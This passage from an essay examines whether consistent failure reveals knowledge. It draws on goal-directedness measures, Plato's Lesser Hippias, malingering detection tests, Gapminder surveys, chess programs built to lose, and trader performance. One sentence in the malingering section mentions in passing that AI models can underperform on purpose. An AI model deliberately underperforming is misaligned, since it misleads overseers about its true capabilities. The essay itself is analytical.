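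Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), replied that all behaviour can be interpreted as maximising expected utility. His example is a robot that just twitches. It perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot in fact does in each situation and 0 to anything else. But the robot isn't trying to twitch, and it would do nothing to protect its ability to twitch in future.

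Everything on the teacher's desk also maximises some utility function. The rock perfectly maximises one that rewards lying still, and the coin-flipper maximises one that gives every answer the same reward. If maximising some utility function were enough to have a goal, and reaching that goal were enough to be intelligent, then nothing could fail and even the rock would be highly intelligent. Shah more sensibly concludes that maximising some utility function is not enough to make behaviour goal-directed.

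Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument but thinks it leaves out why we attribute goals at all. Suppose we have to write a program that predicts the twitching robot. It could print "twitch" over and over, or it could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement and choose the one that scores highest on the robot's made-up utility function. The second program is much longer and predicts nothing extra, because we had to watch the robot before we could write down its function. For the same reason, we don't attribute goals to bottle caps, but we do attribute them to chess programs because asking what would win the game is usually the easiest way to predict the next move.

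AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* objects to the trick for another reason, which is that behaviour isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function to fit it. A person who keeps paying pennies to get the same apple back is wasting money by her own standards, whatever utility function someone else writes down for her.

Fernandez's answer makes goals depend on the observer, as Dennett's does. In a comment on the post, Shah pointed out that many people with little technical knowledge get on best with their laptops by treating them as if they wanted something. Fernandez's partial reply is that, besides asking what is easiest for a particular person, we can ask which of the two kinds of program is shorter. The choice of programming language changes the difference in length by no more than a fixed amount. This limits the disagreement,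 but for something as simple as a thermostat, the choice of language might still determine which program is shorter.

### Counting the goals that a policy would serve

We can also ask how many goals a policy would serve. The twitching robot's policy is the best one for a reward function made to fit it, but it may be the best for hardly any others. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, build a measure on this idea, using two ways of picking a policy at random. In *policy sampling*, we pick an action at random for every state the agent could be in. In *reward sampling*, we give every possible move a random reward between −1 and 1 and then find the best policy for those rewards. The goal-directedness of a policy is

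G = P(policy | reward sampling) / P(policy | policy sampling)

A policy with G above 1 comes up more often when we start from rewards than when we pick actions at random, and one with G below 1 comes up less often.

Suppose an agent is in one of two rooms, and at each step it can stay or go to the other room. It has four fixed policies: settle in the first room, settle in the second, keep moving between them, or stay in whichever room it starts in. Policy sampling picks each with probability 1/4. For reward sampling, assume the agent is so patient that only its long-run average reward matters. If staying in one of the rooms gives the highest average reward, the best policy is to settle there, wherever the agent starts. If the average reward for the two moves between rooms is higher than the reward for staying in either room, the best policy is to keep moving.

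| Policy | Reward sampling | Policy sampling | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in the first room | 17/48 | 1/4 | 1.42 |
| Settle in the second room | 17/48 | 1/4 | 1.42 |
| Keep moving | 7/24 | 1/4 | 1.17 |
| Stay wherever it is | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

Staying put everywhere is best only if both rooms give exactly the same reward, which almost never happens with random rewards. A rock in one of these rooms also stays put, so its G is 0 if we treat it as something that could have moved. If we treat it as having only one option, there is only one policy, both methods always pick it, and G is 1 whatever the rewards are. Tossing a coin at every step is not one of the four fixed policies, and it would almost never be the best choice under random rewards, because staying and leaving would have to be equally good in both rooms.

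So the measure answers the trivialisation objection, since the existence of one made-up reward function no longer counts for much. But a cat that wants only to be left where it is would get the same 0 as the rock, although its goal is easy to state. The measure also fails to separate the four policies if the agent cares only about the very next reward, because each room then becomes a separate choice and all four get a G of 1.

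The teacher's test has the same problem. If we give every possible answer a random reward, and no answer affects the later questions, each of the 1,048,576 completed answer sheets is equally likely to be the best one. The expert, the reverser and the candidate who always writes "true" all get a G of exactly 1. The measure can detect goals only where some actions open up or close off others.

Xu and Rivera can't count reward functions directly in most realistic settings, so they train a classifier to guess whether a policy came from reward sampling or policy sampling. If both are equally common and the classifier gives a probability p to reward sampling, then G = p / (1 − p). They tested this method on 10,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always choose to stay where it was. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed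 put, and policies from random rewards did so less often. But when they generated environments with less structure, the best policies for 10,000 random reward functions were spread almost evenly over the possible policies, which makes them hard to tell from random ones.

They also tried a version in which only a few moves carry rewards, because a goal that takes few rewards to specify is simpler. In the small environments, their classifiers couldn't reliably distinguish policies based on a few rewards from those based on many. A related test on a language model was more successful. They fine-tuned the model on its errors at either every word fragment of a text or only a few, and a classifier could tell which from the model's internal activity, even on a different set of mathematics problems. This shows that the two kinds of training leave different traces, but it is much weaker evidence that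 either model had a goal, because nobody had an independent way to check. Another approach, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, measures how well a particular goal predicts an agent's choices.

### Measuring something that has no goal

In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) largely agree with Legg and Hutter. They allow that intelligence might be partly "contemplative", but cannot see how to measure intelligence in an agent without goal-driven behaviour, so they make reward the goal in every environment. They also require the agent to act, because a tester can judge its actions objectively but not what goes on inside it.

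This is a reasonable assumption for designing a test, but it doesn't give a goal to an agent that has none, and the test will still produce a score for a rock. In the procedure that Schaul and colleagues propose, the agent practises a game for as long as it likes, then decides when its score should begin to count. An agent that never decides gets 0. A rock would therefore get 0 in every game, and in a game with negative scores it would score higher than an agent that had tried to win and played badly. One measure that allows negative intelligence also gives exactly 0 to any agent that ignores its rewards.

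Neither score of 0 is evidence of stupidity. The agent that played badly may well be stupid, since it was attempting something it could get wrong. The rock made no attempt, so its higher score is no reason to call it more intelligent than the agent.

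## How much must an agent know to be wrong every time?

The rock scores 0 on the teacher's true/false test because it answers nothing. It is much harder to answer all twenty questions and still score 0, and Plato's *Lesser Hippias*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, explains why. In it, Hippias, a travelling teacher, boasts that he excels at everything, including arithmetic, and could say at once what 3 times 700 is. Socrates points out that Hippias would also be the best person to give a wrong answer, because he could do so every time, while an ignorant man who wanted to lie might "sometimes stumble upon the truth".

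Hippias agrees that in geometry and astronomy too, the person best able to tell the truth is also best able to say something false. This is awkward for him, because he has just treated the honest Achilles and the lying Odysseus as opposites.

### Is it better to fail on purpose?

Socrates then asks who is better, someone who errs on purpose or someone who errs without meaning to. A runner who runs slowly on purpose is a better runner than one who can't go any faster. An archer who misses deliberately has a better mind for archery than one who misses by accident, and Hippias would rather limp on purpose than because he can't help it. Socrates suggests that justice is also a kind of power or knowledge. If so, the person who does wrong on purpose, "if there be such a man", must be the good man. Hippias refuses to accept this. "Nor can I agree with myself", Socrates replies, though he can't see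 how to avoid the conclusion.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, the argument assumes that people can do wrong voluntarily and that they act well or badly by using a teachable skill. Socrates rejects both assumptions elsewhere, so the conclusion follows from Hippias's beliefs but not from Socrates's.

Aristotle, in *Metaphysics* V.29, calls the proof misleading because it treats anyone who is able to deceive as a deceiver. He also thinks it is wrong about limping, since someone who limps on purpose is only imitating a lame man. If he were actually lame on purpose, he would presumably be worse than a man who couldn't help it, and Aristotle thinks the same is true of character. By this reasoning, the reverser, who knew every answer and wrote the opposite, is imitating ignorance. He is a better student than someone who is ignorant, but not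 necessarily a better person.

Socrates also doesn't mention a difference between the liar and the runner. Anyone can run slowly, so a slow time isn't evidence of speed, and we have to know that a runner was holding back before we can call him the better runner. The liar's consistent failure is evidence of knowledge, because a person who doesn't know the right answers can't be sure of avoiding them. The strength of that evidence depends on how many wrong answers there are to choose from.

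### Two options or more

The question about 3 times 700 is a poor example of Socrates' point. An ignorant man who named a number at random would almost never say 2,100, so he could lie almost as reliably as Hippias. But if the question were whether 3 times 700 is more than 2,000, he would tell the truth about half the time.

Suppose a test has n questions, each with k options, and only one option is right. For someone who guesses blindly,

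P(all wrong) = ((k − 1) / k)ⁿ

P(all right) = (1 / k)ⁿ

With twenty questions, this gives:

| Options per question | Guesser gets all 20 wrong | Guesser gets all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 4 | 0.32% | About 9 in 10 trillion |
| 10 | 12% | 1 in 100 billion billion |

Alexander and Hutter, in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, observe that getting every question wrong on a true/false IQ test is as hard as getting every one right, and they quote the passage about the ignorant liar. The first row of the table supports this. But with four options, a guesser is about 3.5 billion times as likely to get everything wrong as everything right. If 1,000 people guessed every answer on the four-option test, we should expect about three to score 0.

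A candidate can also guarantee a 0 on the four-option paper without knowing any right answers, as long as she can recognise one wrong option for each question and choose it. If she wanted a good mark instead, she could rule out that option and guess among the other three, scoring between 6 and 7 points on average. On the true/false paper, recognising the wrong option also tells her the right one, so the same skill could earn her all 20 points.

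The teacher faces the same limit when he tries to learn from a sheet of wrong answers. On the four-option paper he can only cross out one option per question, which leaves three, whereas on the true/false paper he could swap each answer for the right one.

An agent can do worse than chance without being wrong every time. Suppose a candidate knows half the answers on the 20-question true/false test, gets those wrong on purpose and guesses the rest. She will average 5 points, while someone who guesses every answer scores 5 or less only about 2% of the time. On a 100-question test, she could average 40 points by knowing only 20 answers and getting them wrong, and a guesser scores 40 or less about 3% of the time. A longer test can therefore detect deliberate failure by someone who knows a smaller share of the answers.

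### People who pretend not to know

Neuropsychologists use this arithmetic to detect people who feign an impairment. In a *forced-choice test*, the examinee must choose between two answers to each of a series of questions, guessing if necessary. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) explain in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that a person who remembers nothing about an event will be right about half the time. Someone who remembers it but wants to hide this will tend to avoid the right answers, and may score too low for the result to come from guessing.

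*A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering* describes a common example, the Test of Memory Malingering.

According to the review, the examinee looks at 50 line drawings, then sees each one next to a new drawing and has to say which is familiar. Someone who guesses would get 25 right on average, and 18 or fewer about 3% of the time. But examiners become suspicious at 45 or fewer in the second round, because the task is easier than it looks and people who fake impairment wrongly assume that a real patient would do badly.

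These two thresholds depend on different evidence. A score of 40 is suspicious because real patients usually do better, which researchers can learn only by testing patients. A score of 15 is suspicious because even someone with no memory would usually do better by guessing. *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*, a review of such tests, calls a score significantly below chance the *sine qua non* of malingering. It regards scores at or near chance as invalid, and says it is unsettled what scores below the cut-off but far above chance mean.

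Many people who feign impairment do not score below chance. In the laboratory studies that Orthey and colleagues cite, the below-chance criterion detects 40% to 60% of people instructed to feign and correctly clears about 95% of genuine performers. About 40% of the feigners say they deliberately chose wrong answers. Another 45% to 50% expect the examiner to look for this, so they mix right and wrong answers to score near chance. A score near chance may therefore come from real or feigned impairment.

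To tell these apart, Orthey and colleagues asked students to feign red/green colour blindness and warned them that tests would follow. On each of 100 trials, a student saw a red shape and a green one and had to click the green one. The analysis covered the 73 students who followed the instructions and said they had mixed right and wrong answers. People who try to produce a random sequence usually switch too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 trials that adds about ten switches, twice the standard deviation for a real guesser. Over 20 trials it adds only two, which could easily happen by chance.

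Counting the switches helped to separate students who saw solid colours from simulated colour-blind guessers. It did not work reliably for the other students, who saw shapes that varied from solid to nearly transparent. But 27.8% of these students could still be identified because their accuracy rose or fell when the colours were faint. Only 5% of the simulated guessers showed this pattern.

Difficulty also affects how far feigners fall below chance. Orthey and colleagues describe an experiment by Frederick and Foster with 100 puzzles about abstract figures, some very easy and some so hard that healthy people could only guess. Other examinees did well on the easy puzzles and gradually worse as the puzzles got harder. Feigners did worse than chance on the easy puzzles, where they could work out the right answer and avoid it, and rose towards chance on the hard ones, where they couldn't.

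Two other results seem to contradict this. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, compared three tests among 1,032 people undergoing forensic examination. On two of the tests, they found more below-chance scores in the sections that seemed harder. Orthey and colleagues mention a patient who had to recognise a five-digit number after 5, 10 or 15 seconds. He scored at chance after the shortest delay and below chance after the longer ones, although a five-year-old beat chance at all three. These tasks may only have looked harder. If so, examinees had an excuse to be wrong but still knew enough to avoid the right answers. A really hard question would have left them without that knowledge.

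Greve and colleagues recommend using several tests, because several are more likely than one to produce a below-chance score. But this also gives an honest guesser more opportunities to be unlucky. If each test has a 5% threshold, someone who guesses through three separate tests will fall below at least one threshold about 14% of the time.

*Victoria Symptom Validity Test performance*, a review of 374 patients' results by Loring, Larrabee and colleagues, defines intentional distortion as a score statistically below chance on the hard items. The definition assumes intention, but the score shows only that the examinee's answers depended on the correct ones. An examinee could also get such a score by misreading the instructions, like the candidate who thought "true" was the mark for a false statement. Simple instructions make this unlikely. When Orthey and colleagues asked their students to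 answer 20 more trials honestly, nobody made a mistake.

The examiner also has to assume that a person who knew nothing would have no preference for the wrong answers. If the new drawings in a memory test looked more familiar than the old ones, someone who didn't remember the old ones could do worse than chance without hiding anything. AI models can also underperform on purpose, but their scores can fall below chance without anyone intending it.

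### Wrong answers that people believe

In 2017 Gapminder, a foundation co-founded by the physician Hans Rosling, tested what people in 14 rich countries knew about the world. Polling companies gave about 12,200 people twelve questions with three options each. In one question, which appears in Ipsos' *Mind the gap* (2017), they told people that 30-year-old men worldwide have spent 10 years in school on average, and asked how many years women of the same age have spent. The right answer is 9.

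Someone guessing at random would average 4 right answers out of 12, but the average score was 2.2. Only 10% of people got more than 4 right, compared with about 37% expected from guessing. Another 15% got every question wrong, about nineteen times as many as guessing would produce. Gapminder exaggerates in calling this almost impossible for a monkey that picks at random, since it would happen about once in 130 attempts.

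Some people also seem to be more consistently mistaken than others. The average score was 2.2, so if everyone had been equally likely to get any given question right, and each answer had been independent of the others, at most 9% of people would have scored 0. The actual figure was 15%.

Gapminder left a thirteenth question, about climate experts' forecasts, out of these results because 87% of people got it right. Including it would raise the average to about 3.1 out of 13, still well below the 4.3 expected from guessing. Scores on the other questions varied widely. Gapminder's *How much of the excess heat from global warming is captured*, a page of results from the same survey, gives one of the lowest scores, 9%, for a question about endangered animals. Gapminder's *Thirty years ago, 56% of the world's population lived in low-income countries* reports that 37% of people answered another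 question correctly, slightly better than chance.

Nobody had asked these people to fail, and they had no obvious reason to. Rosling says in Quick and Dirty Tips' extract from *Factfulness*, his book about the quiz, that by ignorance he does not mean stupidity or anything intentional. Gapminder blames false beliefs for the wrong answers, especially the belief that the world is getting worse. In the later *Refugee Misconception Study* (2023), people in seven countries got an average of 2.1 out of nine questions right, which Gapminder again describes as worse than random.

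Someone who thinks everything is getting worse can do badly on such a quiz without knowing any of the facts in it. She chooses the gloomiest option each time, much as one candidate wrote "true" for every statement, and scores 0 if the right answer is always more cheerful. Her score then depends on what the quiz's writers knew, because they chose the questions and the wrong options. Someone's answers may therefore be wrong too consistently to be luck, even though she knew nothing about the right ones.

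False beliefs of this kind can also change, which is another reason not to equate them with stupidity. According to Gapminder (2017), the share of Swedes who answered a question about vaccination correctly rose from 8% in an earlier survey to 27% in 2017. That was still below chance, but they did better than chance for the first time on questions about poverty trends.

### When does it help to reverse the answers?

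A *classifier* is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as people who are feigning and people who are not. Many classifiers give each case a score, and researchers often judge them by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a random case from the category the classifier is meant to detect scores higher than a random case from the other category, with a tie counting as half. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and one that gives random scores has an expected AUC of 0.5.

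If we reverse the order of all the scores, the AUC becomes 1 minus its old value, so a classifier with an AUC of 0.1 becomes a very good one with an AUC of 0.9. The improvement will carry over to new cases only if the original AUC was below 0.5 for a reason that still applies to them.

The colour-blindness experiment shows how uncertain this can be. Orthey and colleagues treated a low number of right answers as a sign of feigning. For students who saw shapes of varying transparency, this sign had an AUC of 0.39, because the feigners tended to get more right answers than the simulated guessers. Reversing the sign would raise the AUC to 0.61, but the 95% confidence interval for the original value ran from 0.28 to 0.51, so the low value could be partly luck. For students who saw only solid colours, the AUC was 0.53, and reversing the sign would lower it to 0.47.

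We can also easily be misled if we decide whether to reverse the answers after seeing the results. Suppose the teacher lets the coin-flipper swap all her answers whenever she scores below 10. Her average rises from 10 to about 11.8, although she knows no more than before. To avoid this, we have to decide whether to reverse using one set of cases and measure the result on another. Anyone hoping to profit by reversing a losing trader's trades faces the same problem.

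How much data this takes depends on how regular the failure is. If the teacher knows that a candidate is always right or always wrong, one question is enough to find out which. A classifier that is right on 40% of cases is much harder to recognise. In a trial of 25 cases, it would get more than half right about 15% of the time, and we would then wrongly leave it unchanged.

Reversal is less useful when there are more than two options. If we crossed out a typical respondent's answers to Gapminder's twelve questions and guessed between the two options left for each, we would average 4.9 right answers, only about one more than if we had guessed among all three. On the climate question, which most people answered correctly, the same method would succeed less than 7% of the time.

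Sometimes a classifier scores below chance because of how researchers test it. In *leave-one-out cross-validation*, they set one case aside, train the classifier on all the others, test it on the case they set aside, and repeat this for every case. Suppose there are twenty cases, ten in each category, and the classifier predicts whichever category was more common in its training data. When the researchers set aside a case from the first category, the classifier trains on nine cases from that category and ten from the second, so it predicts the second. The reverse happens when they set aside a case from the second category, so the classifier gets all twenty cases wrong.

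A guesser would get all 20 cases wrong about once in a million attempts, but the program does it every time without using any information about the individual cases. This happens because the researchers started with ten cases in each category, so the other nineteen labels reveal the twentieth. If they reversed the predictions, the program would score 20 out of 20 in this test and still be useless on a new case. A better solution is to set aside one case from each category at a time, which leaves nine of each, so the program has no majority to follow and can only guess.

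A more interesting failure, which machine-learning researchers call *anti-learning*, comes from the pattern in the data. A program learns from its training cases and then does consistently worse than chance on new cases from the same source. A staircase light with one switch at the top and another at the bottom is a simple example. Flipping either switch always changes the light. Suppose the light is off when both switches are down, and someone who has seen three of the four possible settings predicts the fourth from the most similar ones, those that differ by a single switch:

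| Setting to predict | Light in the most similar settings | Prediction | Actual light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both down | On | On | Off |
| Top up, bottom down | Off | Off | On |
| Top down, bottom up | Off | Off | On |
| Both up | On | On | Off |

The prediction is wrong in all four cases because the most similar settings of this light always have opposite results, although it is usually sensible to expect similar cases to turn out alike. Reversing the predictions makes them all correct, and the reversed rule also works for other staircase lights with the same wiring. But once the person has seen all four settings, the most similar earlier case is the same setting, so the original rule is always right and the reversed rule is always wrong.

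## What do consistent losers in games and markets show?

Someone who gets every answer wrong on a long true/false test usually has to know the right ones. But someone can lose every game of chess, or lose money on the stock market year after year, without knowing how to win. A chess player faces an opponent who is trying to win, and a trader pays a fee on every trade, good or bad. Either is enough to make someone who knows nothing lose consistently.

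### A scale without a zero

Chess players measure strength with *Elo ratings*, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If a win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0, the ratings predict a player's average score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

Two players with equal ratings should average 0.5 against each other. A player with 400 points more than her opponent should average about 0.91. After each game her rating moves towards the result:

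change in rating = K × (actual score − expected score)

K is a constant that sets how much one game can change a player's rating. If K is 20 and a player rated 2,400 loses to one rated 2,000, her rating falls by about 18 points and his rises by the same amount.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so we could add 1,000 points to everyone's rating, or subtract 1,000, without changing any prediction. A rating of 0 therefore doesn't mean that a player has no ability, and a negative rating doesn't mean a talent for losing. *Playing Strength*, a page on ChessProgramming.org, explains that programmers can't measure a chess program's strength absolutely and have to infer it from its results against other players.

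A single rating can also hide what a player can do. A commenter in *chess elo of random play*, a forum discussion, imagines a program that tosses a coin before each game. On heads it plays like Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and on tails it plays as badly as it can. It would win about half its games against almost any human, so its rating would depend on whom we tested it against. It would be rated about 1,000 after playing opponents rated 1,000, and about 2,000 after playing opponents rated 2,000.

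### Players built to lose at chess

We learn little about very weak players from ordinary tournaments, because these players lose every game and their ratings keep falling. Tom Murphy VII, a computer scientist, tried to solve this by holding a tournament for programs that barely play chess. He describes it in "Elo World", a paper in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2019*. SIGBOVIK is a joke conference, but the tournament was real. It took tens of thousands of hours of processor time, and the final ratings use more than 400 games between every pair of players.

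Some of the 53 programs were normal chess engines. Others followed a simple rule, and Murphy designed a few to be as bad as possible. No program could resign or claim a draw. The engines beat the others so consistently that Murphy couldn't measure the gap from those games alone. He therefore added versions of Stockfish that played some moves at random. Every program started with a rating of 1,000. Murphy then ran through the results in random order 20 times, adjusting the ratings by smaller amounts as he went, and took each program's median rating from 19 such calculations.

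| Program | How it chooses a move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, large search | Looks for the best move, examining up to a million positions | 2,644 |
| Stockfish, weakest setting | Looks for the best move at the lowest difficulty level | 1,336 |
| Almost random | Plays one strong move in 64 and the rest at random | 463 |
| Random | Picks any legal move with equal probability | 439 |
| Huddle | Keeps its pieces close to its own king | 400 |
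| Generous | Offers the opponent as much material as possible | 343 |
| Alphabetical | Plays the first legal move in alphabetical order | 321 |
| Pacifist | Avoids checkmates, checks and captures | 287 |
| Worstfish | Plays the move that Stockfish thinks is best for the opponent | 189 |

Sixteen programs finished below the random mover. Its rating of 439 doesn't predict how it would do against a human beginner rated 439. A commenter in the forum discussion expects that such a beginner, who can at least see captures, would beat it easily. The 53 ratings average 1,000 because everyone started there and each game only transferred points between the two players. If Murphy had started everyone at 0, the random mover would have finished on about −561 with the same play.

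Some of the programs that finished below the random mover were not designed to lose. Huddle is a defensive strategy. The alphabetical program chooses moves without regard to winning or losing, yet it finished below the generous program, which is designed to give its pieces away. The alphabetical rule happens to produce bad moves, so finishing below the random mover is not enough to show that a program contains any knowledge of chess.

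Worstfish does use knowledge to lose. It has Stockfish, at the weakest setting, rate how good each possible move would be for the opponent, and then plays the best one for them. The same engine at the same setting finished 1,147 points higher when it chose moves to win. But the pacifist came within 98 points of worstfish without using an engine.

Losing to a competent opponent takes little skill, because the opponent is trying to win. By the Elo formula, the random mover would score about one point in 325,000 games against the strongest program. It would fail about as reliably as the reverser does on the true/false test, but it has none of his knowledge. In *future of top engines*, a discussion on a chess forum, a player reports that he started with only a king and one pawn against a random mover with all its pieces, and won four games and drew the fifth.

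A few bad moves can also ruin a well-played game, while one good move rarely rescues a badly played one. Murphy's random mover gained only 24 points when it played one strong move in 64, but the strongest program lost over 200 when it played one random move in 64.

Under the normal rules of chess, a player can lose without making a mistake, by resigning before the first move. Something that does nothing, such as a rock, would also lose when its clock ran out.

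### When both players want to lose

Losing is much harder if the opponent isn't trying to win. The programs that tried least to win in Murphy's tournament almost never won, and their games against one another were mostly draws. The opponent matters in other games too. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, nobody can lose on average to someone who plays at random.

One of Worstfish's few wins was an accident. Its opponent was a program that moves its king as close as possible to the other king and otherwise plays at random. After 36 moves the kings couldn't get any closer, so the program picked a random move, capturing with its queen when it could have given checkmate. Worstfish's only legal reply was a bishop move that gave checkmate.

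Murphy explains that worstfish gets into these situations because Stockfish looks ahead on the assumption that both players will try to win for the rest of the game. Worstfish therefore plays as if its opponents will punish its mistakes, and it may miss that one of them is about to force it to win. So we can't turn a strong player into the best possible loser just by reversing its choice at each move. A very good loser would have to work out how an opponent who is trying to lose would avoid winning.

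Chess composers write problems called *selfmates*, in which White moves first and must force Black to give checkmate within a stated number of moves, while Black tries to avoid it. White has to plan moves that lead to White's own defeat whatever Black replies. Worstfish's opponent had found a selfmate in one move by accident.

In *losing chess*, players must capture whenever they can, and a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces. In 2017 Mark Watkins proved that White can always win by first advancing the king's pawn one square. Anyone could lose all their pieces to an ordinary opponent who was happy to take them, but in losing chess the opponent is also trying to lose pieces, so a long run of wins would be good evidence of skill.

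### Losing money without choosing badly

Costs alone can make a trader lose regularly, even without a clever opponent. Suppose prices are as likely to rise as to fall by the same percentage, and someone makes 250 trades a year, picking at random and putting all his money into each one. Every trade costs him 0.2% in fees and taxes. His picks gain nothing on average, so he can expect to end the year with 0.998²⁵⁰, or about 0.61, of what he started with, a loss of 39%. Someone who bet against each of his picks and paid the same costs would also lose 39% on average.

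The random trader loses very reliably. If each trade gains or loses 1% before costs, he has to be right at least 151 times out of 250 to make a profit, and fewer than one random trader in a thousand would manage it. He would have done better by not trading. But he isn't a reliable failure in the sense of scoring below a random agent, because he trades at random himself.

Suppose a second trader is right only 45% of the time, again on moves of 1%. She loses an average of 0.1% per trade before costs and 0.3% after them. Someone who always made the opposite trade would gain 0.1% before costs and lose 0.1% after them. Over 250 trades, she would lose about 53% of her money and the person trading against her would lose about 22%.

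In general, if p is the share of trades on which a trader is right, m is the size of each move and c is the cost of a trade, the average results are

trader = (2p − 1) × m − c

reverse = (1 − 2p) × m − c

The two results always add up to −2c. With the numbers above, they are:

| Share of trades right | Trader, per trade | Reverse, per trade |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | −0.5% | +0.1% |
| 40% | −0.4% | 0 |
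| 45% | −0.3% | −0.1% |
| 50% | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| 55% | −0.1% | −0.3% |
| 60% | 0 | −0.4% |

If a trader is right between 40% and 60% of the time, she loses money after costs, and so does an outsider who makes the opposite trades at the same costs. The outsider can profit from her mistakes only if she is wrong more than 60% of the time.

The outsider also has to tell a bad trader from an unlucky one. Someone who makes 250 trades in a year and is right on 45% of them gets about 112 right. If 1,000 people made the same number of trades by tossing coins, about 57 would do at least that badly in a given year, and betting against those 57 the next year would gain nothing on average, even before costs.

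Some people can still benefit from the 45% trader's mistakes. Someone who has to buy shares today will pay the fee anyway, so avoiding her picks adds no cost. A bank that can trade for 0.05% would make an average of 0.05% by making the opposite trades.

Real investors often do worse when they trade more. *Investment Strategies Used as Spectroscopy of Financial Markets Reveal New Stylized Facts* divides investors in Chinese shares into four groups, by class of share and by whether they are individuals or institutions. In three of the groups, average returns fell as trading became more frequent. There was no such link among individuals who bought A-shares. Trading costs could explain the pattern, though frequent traders may also differ from other investors in many ways.

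### Funds that stay at the bottom

A mutual fund pools the money of many investors and charges them for managing it. In *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, Carhart (1997) studied whether American funds that did well or badly continued to do so. He included funds that had since closed, because a sample of surviving funds would leave out many of the worst results.

The funds' results did persist, but Carhart attributes almost all of this to investment expenses and to factors that affect many stocks at once. For example, last year's winning funds often held stocks that had recently risen, and such stocks tend to do well for a while longer. He found no support for the idea that some managers were skilled or well informed. The one significant pattern he couldn't explain was that the worst funds kept doing very badly.

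The Investment Scientist (2025), an investment adviser's blog, reports that in Carhart's data an extra percentage point of expenses was associated with a return about 1.5 percentage points lower. The fee itself accounts for only one point of that, so the expensive funds probably had other disadvantages too.

Suppose two funds own exactly the same shares, but one charges 0.5% a year and the other charges 2%. The second will trail the first by about 1.5 percentage points every year because the extra fees go to its management company, even though its manager never makes a worse choice. Investors who notice this can gain by moving to the cheaper fund, but not by betting against the shares the expensive fund owns, because the cheaper fund owns the same ones.

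The very worst funds may have had a fault that an outsider could exploit, but past results have become a less reliable guide to future ones. *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?* reproduces Carhart's results for 1963 to 1993 but finds no significant persistence from 1994 to 2018. Persistence was already weaker in the later years of the first period.

### Day traders in Taiwan

Barber, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *The cross-section of speculator skill*, studied individual traders using the complete records of the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006, which included who made each trade. In an average year, about 450,000 people day traded, meaning they bought and sold the same stock on the same day at least once. The researchers ranked these people by one year's performance and measured how they did in the next, so that luck in the first year couldn't affect the second year's results.

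The table shows three of the groups. Returns are in basis points (hundredths of a percent) per day, adjusted for movements in the whole market. The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes that someone making the opposite trades would get the same prices and pay the same fees.

| Group, by the previous year's trading | Before fees | After fees | Opposite trades, after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
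| 500 traders with the best returns | +61.3 | +37.9 | −84.7 |
| 500 most active traders | +14.4 | −7.4 | −36.2 |
| Traders with past losses | −11.5 | −28.9 | −5.9 |

The traders with past losses chose badly. They lost 11.5 basis points a day before fees, and they did so in a later year, so their failure was more than bad luck. Fees cost them another 17.4 basis points, which is more than anyone could gain by reversing their trades. Even a gain of 11.5 may not be possible, because part of that loss could be the gap between the prices at which people can buy and sell at a given moment, and someone making the opposite trades would have to pay that gap too.

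Before fees, a trader's losses go to whoever is on the other side of the trade, so other people had already profited from these mistakes. An outsider who noticed the pattern later would be competing with them.

The most active traders also lost money, but they were good at picking stocks. Before fees they beat the market by 14.4 basis points a day, but they traded so much that their fees exceeded this gain. Anyone who bet against them because of their losses would have lost nearly five times as much as they did. The traders failed despite their skill because they either misjudged their costs or cared about something besides profit.

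About 20% of day traders made money after fees in a typical year, but Barber and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% could do so predictably. Some of the traders' success was due to skill. Of those who traded in two consecutive years, 6.6% made money in both, compared with the 3.9% expected if success in one year had nothing to do with success in the next.

*Learning fast or slow*, another study of the Taiwanese data, reports that day traders as a group lost money after fees in each of the 15 years. It argues that a newcomer with no special reason to trust her own ability shouldn't start trading in such a market just to find out whether she is good at it. For many of these people, the mistake may have been trading at all, and the only way to benefit from reversing that mistake is to stay out of the market.

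### Trading by coin toss

Many traders try to predict prices from past prices. *Are Random Trading Strategies More Successful than Technical Ones?* (Biondo, Pluchino and colleagues, 2013) compared four rules for doing this with a coin toss, using British, Italian, German and American stock indexes, each with between 3,684 and 5,750 days of data. Every day, each rule predicted whether the index would rise or fall the next day. The momentum rule, for example, predicted a rise if the index was higher than it had been seven days earlier, and another rule always predicted the opposite of the latest change.

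All five methods were right about half the time. Momentum did slightly better on the British index, and other methods did so elsewhere, but the researchers attributed these differences to chance. Over shorter periods, a method could do much better or much worse than 50%. Reversing a method that had failed for several months wouldn't help a trader, because the reversed method would also be right about half the time.

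Biondo and colleagues also conclude that random trading is less risky, because the coin toss had a steadier success rate from one period to the next. That steadiness may come from averaging the results over ten runs. *The beneficial role of random strategies in social and financial systems* (2012), an earlier paper by three of them, points out that such an average is meaningful only for the random strategy. The other rules make the same predictions in every run. When they divided the British data into 30 periods, each lasted about 124 days. Over a period of that length, a single coin-tosser's success rate has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, while the average of ten coin-tossers has one of about 1.4. If the published figures compare ten coin-tossers with one user of each rule, an individual who trades at random shouldn't expect the same steadiness.

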